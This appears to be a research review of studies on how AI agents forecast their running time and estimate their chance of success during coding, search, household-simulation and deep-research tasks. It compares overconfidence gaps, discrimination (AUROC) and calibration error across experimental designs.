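They found a slope β of 0.89 for both Fable 5.1 and Sol, and 1.12 for Astra. These slopes and each agent's average overestimate (a geometric mean) give the following ratios of forecast to actual running time. The top and bottom rows come from the fitted lines.

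| Actual running time | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the average | 1.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Average | 1.3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Ten times the average | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Fable 5.1 and Sol overestimate their running time less on longer tasks, while Astra overestimates more, but the trends are weak. A β of 1 would mean that forecasts grow in proportion to running time. The 95% intervals for Sol (0.78 to 1.01) and Astra (0.97 to 1.29) include 1, and only Fable 5.1's (0.78 to 0.99) excludes it. An earlier study by the same researchers, with Fable 5 and Sol, sorted tasks into four groups by running time and also found that forecasts for longer tasks were closer to the time the agents needed.

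Part of this pattern can appear even when forecasts are as good as the available information allows. Suppose two tasks look identical beforehand, but one takes 5 minutes and the other takes 20. A forecast of 10 minutes for each is reasonable. But when the tasks are sorted by actual running time, the agent seems to overestimate the short one by a factor of two and underestimate the long one by the same factor. Any comparison that groups runs by a length known only afterwards has this problem, including comparisons by step count. This effect could account for slopes a little below 1, like those of Fable 5.1 and Sol, but not for Astra's.

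Forecasts followed length far less closely within a single kind of task. In a preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild programs from a working copy and its documentation, and each forecast at the start of a run how long it would take. Both tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the program. The slopes were 0.24 and 0.19, so a run ten times as long had a forecast only about 1.7 or 1.5 times as long. Opus 4.8's average forecast of 99 minutes was fairly close to the actual 85 because its runs happened to be about as long as its usual guess. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes and took 17.5.

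The newer models may be better forecasters. The 222 tasks are also much more varied, and predicting that a research project will take longer than a multiple-choice question is easier than predicting which of two programs will take longer to rebuild. A slope near 1 across 18 benchmarks does not guarantee a similar slope within any of them.

When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Opus 5 and Sol the documentation, and then a working environment to explore, the models' forecasts did not become consistently more accurate, and Sol predicted longer times. Fable 5 forecast that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol forecast about three times as long, so their forecasts for themselves were not simply estimates of human time. Both models expected to be no faster than a person on short tasks but about ten times faster on the longest ones.

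### A small model that changes from over- to underestimation

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found a clearer reversal on much shorter tasks. Models completed each of 68 tasks in coding, reasoning, writing and other areas in a single response lasting 1 to 90 seconds. Before each task, Garikaparthi asked the model how many seconds it would need.

GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small models that Garikaparthi ran on local hardware typically underestimated. Qwen3-8B's median forecast was 0.78 times the actual duration, and OLMo3-7B's was 0.55 times. OLMo3-7B overestimated the time for tasks labeled trivial (1.15 times the actual duration) and easy (1.79 times), but underestimated it for tasks labeled hard (0.69 times) and very hard (0.39 times).

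This apparent growth in optimism need not come from any judgement about length. The correlation between OLMo3-7B's forecasts and its actual durations was −0.06, so its forecasts contained almost no information about how long a task would take. A model that guessed 20 seconds every time would also overestimate 10-second tasks and underestimate 50-second ones.

Tasks labelled as harder also did not always take longer. Garikaparthi selected 11 pairs in which the task with the harder label finished sooner. In one, a cache-management program labelled "hard" took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle labelled "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of the 11 pairs, fewer than expected from guessing. It seems to have judged duration by apparent difficulty. Researchers who use difficulty labels as a substitute for length could make the same mistake.

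A smaller test covered six multi-step jobs, such as building a web page and debugging a project with several files. Forecasts were off by a factor of 5 to 10, whether or not the agent succeeded.

### Why misjudging duration differs from misjudging success

A forecast of running time can be badly wrong without affecting the result. An agent might expect to need 30 minutes, then finish in 10 and pass every test. A slow server, which the model usually cannot foresee, makes a run longer, but if there is no time limit, the delay does not make the work worse.

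A deadline links the two judgements. With a limit of 20 minutes, the same agent would expect to run out of time on a task it can finish comfortably, so overestimating duration would make it underconfident about success.

Stopping too early can also make an agent's forecasts of both its running time and its chance of success too high. The agent may plan for an hour of work, conclude after 15 minutes that the job is done, and leave several requirements unmet. *AgentTime* times each run until the agent ends it, whether or not the result is correct, so some runs may have been shorter than forecast because the agent gave up on checking or missed part of the task.

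In preliminary studies by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents forecast how long they would take to rebuild a program and, after finishing, estimated their score on hidden tests from 0 to 100. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. Opus 4.8's time forecasts were about right on average, while GPT-5.5's were roughly four times too long. In a later version, Opus 5 and Sol both tended to overestimate running time. Sol also overestimated its score, while Opus 5 usually underestimated its own, typically by more than 10 points. The score estimates are not forecasts of the chance of success, but the results show that the direction of an agent's error about time does not predict the direction of its error about quality.

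Time forecasts help show whether agents can tell which tasks are long. An agent must be able to do this before it can lower its confidence on those tasks. The slopes near 1 in *AgentTime* suggest that recent agents can do this when the tasks are varied enough. If such agents are more overconfident on long tasks, failing to recognise length is probably not the only reason. They may recognise that a task is long but underestimate how much that reduces their chance of finishing it correctly.

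## Estimates repeated during coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked coding agents for repeated estimates as they worked. For most of the models, later estimates were no better than earlier ones at telling successful runs from failed ones. The researchers had expected improvement, and an agent that has started work does have more information to use, such as an error message that points to the fault or a repair that broke other tests.

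The average estimate, however, should stay level. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey) defines the right estimate at each point as the probability of success given the run so far. This estimate can move up and down within a run, but its average over a fixed set of runs equals their success rate at every point, apart from chance variation. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, correct estimates average about 40% both at the start, when they may all be similar, and near the end, when most are close to 0% or 100%. A steady rise or fall in the average over the same runs therefore means the estimates were wrong at some point.

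The average rose for Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models and fell for the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

### An estimate after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues ran their bug-fixing experiment with five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT 5.1 twice because they tested it with reasoning on and off. Agents could make up to 70 tool calls, but this limit rarely mattered. After every call, the researchers told the agent how many calls it had used and asked how likely it was to fix the problem with those it had left. When the agent said it was finished, they told it that tests would follow and asked how likely it was that its changes had worked.

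On average, every Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The size of these changes, too, appears only in charts.

With 499 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a success rate is at most about 4.4 percentage points. This uncertainty affects the size of the gap but not its trend over a fixed set of runs.

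To see whether the models had learned which runs would succeed, Barkan and colleagues compared each model's AUROC after its first tool call with its AUROC after it submitted its answer. The improvement was statistically significant for four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 with reasoning off.

### Why Sonnet's discrimination rose and then fell

The Sonnet models' AUROC improved over the early steps and then dropped below its starting value. According to Barkan and colleagues, these models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail.

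| Run | Outcome | Step 1 | Step 15 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | Success | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | Failure | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| D | Failure | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Overconfidence gap | | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.625 |

By step 15, the two successful runs have higher estimates than all the failing runs, so the ranking is perfect. By step 50, the failing runs' estimates have caught up, and the ranking is worse than at the start. The gap grows throughout, even while the ranking is improving.

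Such an agent's estimates would be most useful for deciding which runs to stop if they were collected early in the work. Several Sonnet models did recover some discrimination at the very end, when their AUROC improved significantly as they reflected on their submitted answers. The OpenAI models' AUROC rose as they worked, except for GPT 5.1 with reasoning on.

### How Barkan and colleagues treat finished runs

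If a run ended before step 70, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward. For example, a run that finished at step 20 with an estimate of 90% counts as 90% at every later step through 70. Every average therefore covers all the tasks, so the rise in Sonnet's confidence cannot come from less confident runs dropping out (a survivor effect).

But carrying estimates forward changes the meaning of the later averages. An agent gives its last estimate when it declares its repair finished, so it is probably confident in the repair at that point. As more runs end, the average includes more of these final estimates.

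The average can then climb gradually even if confidence within each run jumps only at the end. Suppose an agent always reports 60% confidence while it works and 90% when it finishes, and its runs end at an even rate between steps 10 and 70. The average is 60% at step 10, 75% at step 40 and 90% at step 70.

The same process could produce the rise and fall in Sonnet's AUROC. Easier tasks tend to finish sooner and succeed more often, so successful runs would reach their high final estimates before failed runs reached theirs. Barkan and colleagues do not report estimates by distance from the end of the run, which would show whether confidence grew throughout the run or mainly near the end.

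### Estimates at fixed shares of a run

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger code changes than SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks require changes to 107 lines in 4.1 files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and separate agents running on the same models gave the estimates.

During the run, the estimating agent received the task, the code and the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the working agent's steps. Its instructions were to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the working agent had identified the root cause and whether the working agent showed signs of confusion. The estimating agent could read files but could not run code, so it could not test the repair.

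The table gives the overconfidence gap at each point.

| Model | Success rate | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.28 | +0.12 | +0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +0.77 | +0.65 | +0.58 | +0.45 | +0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +0.37 | +0.31 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.34 |

Between the 25% and 75% marks, the average estimate fell by 20 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro and by 41 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before the run, so they could vary little from task to task.

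Claude's estimates ended up 10 percentage points too low. With 100 tasks and a 27% success rate, sampling error in the success rate alone is about nine points either way, nearly as large as the gap.

### Why the growing doubt was uninformative

Kaddour and colleagues call the fall in confidence "cold feet". Between the 25% and 75% marks, confidence fell on 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude's. Average confidence never differed by more than 0.05 between successful and failed runs. This suggests the doubt did not come from recognising mistakes, which should have lowered confidence more in the runs that failed.

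Claude's confidence dropped more in runs that succeeded (0.46 on average) than in runs that failed (0.38), though the correlation was weak (r = −0.20, p = 0.04). If anything, a user who stopped the runs with the largest drops would have stopped a slightly larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones. The correlations for GPT-5.2-Codex (−0.03) and Gemini (0.15) were not statistically significant.

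Claude's average estimate fell from 37% at the halfway point to 17% at the three-quarter mark, so it must have matched the true success rate of 27% somewhere in between. An experiment that collected estimates only at that point would have shown no overconfidence, even though Claude's estimates distinguished successes from failures barely better than guessing.

The ECE shows the same pattern. Claude's gap was equally far from zero at 50% and 75%, where its ECE was 0.19 and 0.21, respectively. Those values are about twice the size of the gap, so many individual estimates were too high and many others too low, even where the average was nearly right.

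During the run, AUROC stayed near 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini and fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, but their intervals for estimates made before and after the run extend 0.12 to 0.15 on either side. Changes of 0.10 or 0.15 based on 22 or 27 successful runs could be largely due to chance.

### Higher confidence in the finished patch

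Confidence rose again when the reviewing agent saw the patch, the finished set of code changes. Claude's average estimate rose from 17% at the three-quarter mark to 61%, although only 27% of its patches passed the tests. The average rose from 47% to 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 67% to 77% for Gemini.

Besides the last quarter of the work, two other changes could have caused this jump. The reviewer saw the patch applied to the code but no longer saw the record of how the working agent had produced it, including false starts and failed commands. The instructions had also changed from looking for signs of confusion to estimating whether the patch was correct. Kaddour and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time.

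One of their examples shows how a finished patch can lead a reviewer to discount a risk that was obvious beforehand. The task was to add a dark-mode option to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the run, the estimating agent put the chance of success at 45%. It said the biggest risk was that the working agent would need to know the exact name of the setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, and couldn't look it up. After the run, the reviewer saw code that added the option, limited it to the right software version and seemed logically sound. It raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The reviewer had little reason to dismiss the original worry, since sound logic was no evidence that the name was right.

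Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a patch makes an agent judge how plausible the code looks instead of how hard the task is. For all three models, estimates made before the run had a higher AUROC than those made after it, but the differences were small and not statistically significant.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, with bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
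| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, shown where the paper reports them. Nearly all include 0.5, the value expected from guessing, so the evidence that these agents are overconfident is much stronger than the evidence about when they discriminate best.

Combining the estimates from before and after the run involved a trade-off. Compared with using the review alone, taking the lower estimate for each task cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher estimate raised its AUROC to 0.68, the best in the study, but increased its overconfidence gap to 0.44.

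### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

In another version of the review, Kaddour and colleagues told the agent that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases, ways the patch could fail and missing parts, before giving its estimate. The patch and the code were the same.

| Model | Gap, standard review | Gap, bug-finding | ECE, standard review | ECE, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +0.39 | +0.26 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
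| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.55 | +0.40 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.34 | +0.20 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The prompt reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, but all three models remained overconfident. The share of failed patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The extra checking took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per task on average, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the standard review.

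On a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the working agent had to make search results include a book's identifier from Project Runeberg. Its patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the program requests from its search engine. The standard reviewer noted that the program handled other identifiers the same way and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer also checked the function that assembles the results and saw that it left out the new field, so users would never see the identifier even if the search engine returned it. This reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of success, and it failed.

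When most patches fail, lowering every estimate improves calibration even if the model is no better at judging which patches will pass. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the bug-finding prompt lowered estimates for patches that passed and for patches that failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex the reductions were 0.11 and 0.12, so the prompt made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling the two groups apart. Platt scaling, which uses known outcomes to convert stated probabilities into more accurate ones, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's standard reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 under the bug-finding prompt.

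For the other two models, estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones (0.18 versus 0.05 for Gemini and 0.16 versus 0.08 for Claude). Their AUROC also rose. One would expect this pattern if the reviewers were finding real bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

### Possible reasons for the opposite trends

The clearest difference between the experiments is that Barkan and colleagues had the working agent give the estimate, in the same conversation as the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a separate agent that read a transcript. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. This could make a working agent more optimistic than a separate one, perhaps increasingly so as its own work fills the conversation. However, GPT-4o's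 overconfidence fell even though it was also judging its own work.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favor their own work by having them review each other's finished patches on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex put the average chance of success at 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Gemini put it at 72% for its own and 91% for GPT-5.2-Codex's. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favoring their own work cannot explain all of the overconfidence. The test did not cover estimates made during a run, where the two studies disagree.

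Differences in how the researchers aligned the runs could explain more of the conflict. Barkan and colleagues averaged confidence by step index, while Kaddour and colleagues averaged it by share of the run. This difference can matter if confidence dips during the work and recovers at the end. It cannot turn a steady fall into a rise by itself, because if confidence fell steadily in every run, the average by step index would fall too, even with finished runs carried forward.

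Suppose an agent's estimate starts each run at 70%, falls to 50% by the three-quarter mark and ends at 90%. Checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run would show only the decline. If researchers instead averaged the estimates at each step and carried each run's final estimate forward, the average would start at 70% and end at 90%. The two methods would show opposite trends for the same agent.

The late averages in Barkan and colleagues' experiment are therefore closer to the estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected after the run than to those they collected at 75%. Comparing the late averages with the after-run estimates removes much of the disagreement, but not all. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was slightly higher after the run than before it, Claude's was slightly lower and Gemini's was 22 points lower, so none of the three shows a clear overall rise like Sonnet's.

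The requests were also worded differently. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that its budget was more than it needed, which could encourage optimism, while Kaddour and colleagues told the reader to consider signs of confusion. The bug-finding results show that wording can move an average estimate by 15 points, but Kaddour and colleagues used the same instructions at all three checkpoints, so wording alone would not create a trend. It might create one in combination with the growing transcript, because a longer record contains more failed commands for a reader to notice, even in a run that is going well, and an unfinished repair may look more worrying after 30 steps than after ten.

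The benchmarks are not equally hard. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the tasks Barkan and colleagues used as simple bug fixes in familiar open-source code. On SWE-bench Pro, the three models failed 65% to 78% of the time, so a reader would have seen more signs of trouble. But if the reader had responded to those signs accurately, its confidence would have fallen further in failed runs than in successful ones. Harder tasks may still lower confidence generally, in a way that has little to do with whether a run succeeds.

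Both benchmarks also have faults. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), SWE-bench Verified is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its tasks or their solutions in training. A model that recognises a solution has good reason to grow more confident as it works, but recognition would not explain why Sonnet grew more confident on tasks it failed.

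OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. If the sample of 100 had the same share of broken tasks and no agent could pass any of them, GPT-5.2-Codex would have succeeded on 50% of the sound tasks, Gemini on 31% and Claude on 39%. If their average estimates stayed the same, all three would still have been overconfident by at least 22 points after the run. Claude's estimates at the three-quarter mark would have been 22 points too low instead of 10. Broken tasks can change the size of every gap, but they cannot make the estimates fall during a run and rise afterwards.

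No model appears in both experiments, so differences between models remain a possible explanation. Barkan and colleagues tested Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5 and GPT models up to 5.1, while Kaddour and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-4o was the oldest of the OpenAI models and the only one in its experiment to show a substantial fall, so the pattern is not simply that newer models grow more doubtful as they work.

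The figures also come from models that others have since outperformed. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks cannot have an overconfidence gap above 20 percentage points, however inaccurate its confidence estimates are.

To separate these explanations, researchers could use a design that neither study tried. They would ask a working agent and a separate reader for estimates at the same points in the same runs, with identical wording, and continue until after the agent had finished. They would then average the same estimates both by step and by share of the run completed.

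### The gap by total run length

Neither study compared the overconfidence gap in short runs with the gap in long ones. Sonnet's average estimate rose as the work went on, but the final gap could be the same for runs of 15 steps and runs of 60. The falling averages in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment also combine short and long runs at each checkpoint, since the 50% mark may be step 10 in one run and step 30 in another.

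Both teams recorded each run's length, estimates and outcome, which is enough to make the comparison, but their sample sizes would limit its precision. Dividing Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks into three groups by length would leave about 33 in each, and a 35% success rate in a group that size has a 95% margin of error of about ±16 points. Barkan and colleagues' 499 tasks would give about 166 per group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 11 points in success rate between short and long runs.

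Even if the gap were wider in the longest group, length might not be the cause, because agents often take more steps when a task is going badly. The range of lengths is also modest, with at most 70 tool calls in one experiment and about 15 minutes in the other.

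## Estimates repeated during search and simulated household tasks

Agents that search for information are also heavily overconfident late in a run, but again studies disagree about how their overconfidence changes during the run. Lin and colleagues found that it grew, while *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that it shrank between the halfway point and the end.

### The gap at each step on HotpotQA

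Lin and colleagues tested an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. The agent had at most six steps, and in each it could look up an article by title or submit an answer. At each step it also stated the probability that its final answer would be right. It answered 66% of the questions correctly.

In the table, the success rate at each step covers the runs that reached that step. The last column gives the gap after a correction described below. Because of rounding, a gap can differ by 0.01 from the estimate minus the success rate.

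| Step | Runs | Mean estimate | Success rate | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 | +0.41 |

The agent starts underconfident and becomes overconfident. A line fitted to all 954 estimates rises by 0.133 per step, with a 95% interval of 0.102 to 0.161.

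Up to step 3, the gap grows because the mean estimate rises from 0.49 to 0.84, while most runs are still going and their success rate barely changes. After step 3, the mean estimate falls to 0.45, but the gap keeps growing because the success rate of the remaining runs falls by more, as most of the runs that succeed have already ended (the survivor effect).

Only 15 runs reached step 6, so the last row is imprecise. The gap is −0.096 for steps 1 and 2 combined (95% interval −0.149 to −0.041) and +0.286 for steps 4 to 6 combined (+0.144 to +0.415). The change from negative to positive is much larger than the sampling error, but it happens over very few steps, and two thirds of the runs took exactly three steps.

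### How pooling hides the late gap

The gap averages only about +0.01 over all 954 estimates, which makes this agent appear to have almost no overconfidence. The average is so small because the many slightly low estimates from early steps cancel out the fewer but much too high estimates from later ones.

The pooled ECE of 0.125 indicates miscalibration, but errors can still cancel within a bin. An estimate of 0.6 that is too low at step 1 goes into the same bin as one that is too high at step 5.

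Lin and colleagues then tried to correct the estimates by fitting one isotonic regression to all steps together. This method replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed at about that level and never reverses the order of two estimates. The pooled ECE fell to a near-perfect 0.028, but the gap at step 4 hardly changed and the gaps at steps 5 and 6 grew.

The correction depends only on the stated number, so it changes an estimate of 0.5 by the same amount at step 1, where 66% of runs succeed, as at step 6, where 13% do. Steps 1 and 2 supply 599 of the 954 estimates and have the most influence on the fit. The correction raised the early estimates, which were too low, but it also raised the step 6 estimates, which were already too high. The mean corrected estimate is about 0.59 at step 1 and 0.55 at step 6.

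A separate conversion for each step would avoid this, but 15 runs are too few to fit one for step 6. Anyone who recalibrates an agent on ordinary logs will probably have the same problem, because long runs are usually the rarest.

Sorting the estimates by how far through the finished run each was made changes the result at the start. The estimates then show overconfidence in the first quarter of a run, underconfidence in the middle half and overconfidence again in the last quarter. Only runs with at least four steps have a step in the first quarter. There were 55 of these, and about a third succeeded. Both sorting methods show overconfidence at the end.

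### Household tasks with up to 50 steps

Lin and colleagues collected the same kind of estimate in ALFWorld, where agents do simulated chores in at most 50 steps. Runs averaged 33.5 steps for Qwen3.5-9B and 38.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, about ten times as long as those on HotpotQA. They report the gap for the first ten and last ten steps.

| Model | Runs | Success rate | Gap, steps 1–10 | Gap, steps 41–50 |
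|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 512 | 51.4% | −0.117 (−0.180 to −0.052) | +0.420 (+0.362 to +0.480) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 416 | 31.7% | +0.301 (+0.240 to +0.356) | +0.832 (+0.790 to +0.867) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. Llama began overconfident and Qwen underconfident, but the gap widened by about 0.53 for both.

Llama's and Qwen's estimates probably changed by different amounts. Llama's early estimates averaged at most about 0.62, which is its overall success rate plus the early gap. Its late estimates must have averaged at least 0.83 to produce the late gap. So Llama's average estimate rose by at least 20 points, even though few of the runs still going would succeed. Qwen's estimates averaged at most about 0.40 early and at least 0.42 late, so its gap could have widened almost entirely because its successful runs had ended.

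Llama also tended to give higher estimates in failing runs than in successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.293 over all steps. Confidence that rises during a run would have this effect, because late steps come mostly from runs that fail. Qwen's AUROC was 0.533.

The Llama figures leave out 96 runs because Lin and colleagues discarded whole batches when the planner that scores each step took too long. This may have removed some unusually awkward situations.

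The agents also stated their confidence in each action, and these numbers were too low. The gap for single actions went from −0.225 in the early steps to −0.311 in the late ones for Qwen, and from −0.107 to −0.133 for Llama. Late in a run, the agents were underconfident about their next action but overconfident about finishing the task. Lin and colleagues counted an action as correct if it did not lengthen the planner's remaining plan. By that standard, the agents' overestimates of the whole run did not come from overrating individual steps. The standard is lenient, however, and 96% of Llama's actions passed. A stricter one would make the agents look less underconfident about their actions.

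In runs that contained a mistake, the first one came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. The agents' confidence in the mistaken action averaged about 0.85. When the first mistake came early, Qwen finished the task in 3% of runs and Llama in 6%. Many runs were therefore already almost certain to fail long before the last ten steps, where the estimates were furthest from the truth.

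*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports similar overconfidence in ALFWorld for a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, which completed 20% of its runs. Its estimates averaged 0.475 over all steps, while the success rate counted per step was only 0.057, a gap of +0.418. The per-step rate is lower than 20% because failed runs last longer and contribute more steps. In the first three steps the ECE was 0.277. The gap cannot be larger than the ECE, so overconfidence was clearly lower at the start.

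This agent's confidence may have barely changed during runs. In a test on 64 tasks, with the randomness removed from its replies, it gave exactly 50% at the first step of every task. An agent that answers "about one half" at every step would show a widening gap in any environment where failed runs last longest.

### Deep research with up to 80 tool calls

Li and colleagues studied deep research, in which an agent answers a difficult question through many web searches. They used 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, and 289 from its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh. They also used 157 text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

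Five open-weight models attempted every question eight times. They ranged in size from Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion parameters, to Kimi K2.6, with a trillion. The agents could search Google and read web pages, making up to 80 tool calls per run. Average run length varied from 13.5 steps on Humanity's Last Exam to 31.6 on BrowseComp. Another language model judged whether each final answer matched the known one.

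| Point in the run | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 77.1% | 30.8% | +46 points | 0.463 |
| Completion | 65.0% | 30.8% | +34 points | 0.342 |

The ECE equals the gap at both points, so the average does not conceal a group of underconfident runs.

Li and colleagues do not state which models and question sets these figures cover. The 30.8% success rate matches none of their other results. Success averaged between 32% and 50% on the three question sets and between 38% and 62% for the five models, so the calibration figures probably come from a harder subset of the runs.

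Another of their results is hard to reconcile with a 12-point fall in confidence. They compared confidence at the last step with the average over the first 70% of the run, across all 15 combinations of model and question set. Last-step confidence was 15 points above that average in runs that ended with a correct answer and 6 points below it in the others. If 31% of runs succeed, these differences almost cancel, so mean confidence stays about the same. Either confidence peaked around the halfway point, or the calibration figures describe atypical runs. The direction of the change in confidence is therefore less certain than the overconfidence itself.

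In their main experiments, Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to turn up useful information, not how likely the agent was to answer the question correctly. A search can have a 77% chance of finding something useful in a run that has a 31% chance of success. Some of the 46-point gap may therefore come from the wording of the request rather than from misjudgement.

The paper also reports tests of two prompts about the final answer, using Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-zh. Confidence again ranked the runs poorly until close to the end. The paper gives no average confidence for these prompts, so it doesn't show how overconfident the model was about its answers.

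*BrowseConf* (2025) provides more direct evidence of overconfidence about answers on BrowseComp. When models reported 90% to 94% confidence, even the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, was right only 53% of the time, compared with about 30% overall. Confidence still helped predict accuracy, which was close to zero for answers with less than 70% confidence.

### Why the direction differs

Across these studies, agents were highly overconfident late in their runs. Overconfidence was +0.29 in the last three steps on HotpotQA, +0.42 and +0.83 in the last ten steps of ALFWorld, and +0.34 at the end of the deep-research runs. Lin and colleagues also found large overconfidence late in the runs when they repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

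The studies follow different sets of runs, which may account for some of the disagreement about direction. Lin and colleagues group estimates by step number, so their late steps contain only long runs, most of which fail. Li and colleagues group estimates by the share of the run completed and report the same success rate at both points, so the gap between confidence and success can change only if confidence changes. For the long HotpotQA runs, the disagreement looks smaller when only confidence is compared, because the average estimate there also fell from step 4 to step 6.

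Grouping does not fully explain these results, because the average estimate on HotpotQA rose by 35 points between steps 1 and 3 while the success rate stayed nearly constant. Llama's estimates also rose in ALFWorld. Li and colleagues give no average for the start of a run, so confidence in their experiment may also have risen at first and fallen only after the halfway point.

Studies also disagree about how calibration changes at the end of a run. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked search agents to state their confidence after each search and again after writing an answer. In all four versions of Qwen2.5-7B they tested, calibration was worse (ECE was higher) after the answer than after the last search, although the agents had gathered no new evidence in between. In Li and colleagues' experiment, calibration was better at completion than halfway through.

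Xu and colleagues measured large calibration errors. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-7B had an average ECE of 0.633 over eight question sets and answered only 14% of the questions correctly. With so few correct answers, underconfidence can account for very little of that error.

They also looked inside the model for the source of the second confidence figure. In runs with wrong answers, they replaced the model's internal activity at one position in the text with the average from runs with correct answers. Replacing it where the model had stated its earlier confidence raised the later confidence by up to 0.36 on the model's one-digit scale. Replacing it at the end of the answer raised the later confidence by at most 0.07. The later confidence thus depended more on the earlier figure than on the answer the model had just written.

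If an agent can see its previous estimates, it may partly repeat them, and a high number early in the run could keep later ones high. This could affect any experiment that repeatedly asks the same agent for estimates. Kaddour and colleagues avoided the problem on coding tasks by having a separate agent read the record.

### Abandoned searches and early confidence

In the deep-research runs, confidence became useful for telling successes from failures only at the end. Li and colleagues tested signals including stated confidence and several measures based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. None had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%. Stated confidence reached 0.85 at completion. Combining the signals did not improve on stated confidence at any point.

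Halfway confidence estimates do little to identify the runs that will fail. For example, flagging every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point catches 96% of the runs that will fail, but only 64% of the flagged runs fail, barely above the 62% failure rate for all runs. At completion, the same rule catches 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs are failures.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage for the last step in ALFWorld. For a plain agent with a 50-step limit, last-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.783 for the average over the run. Its ECE was still 0.306, so it ranked runs well but was poorly calibrated.

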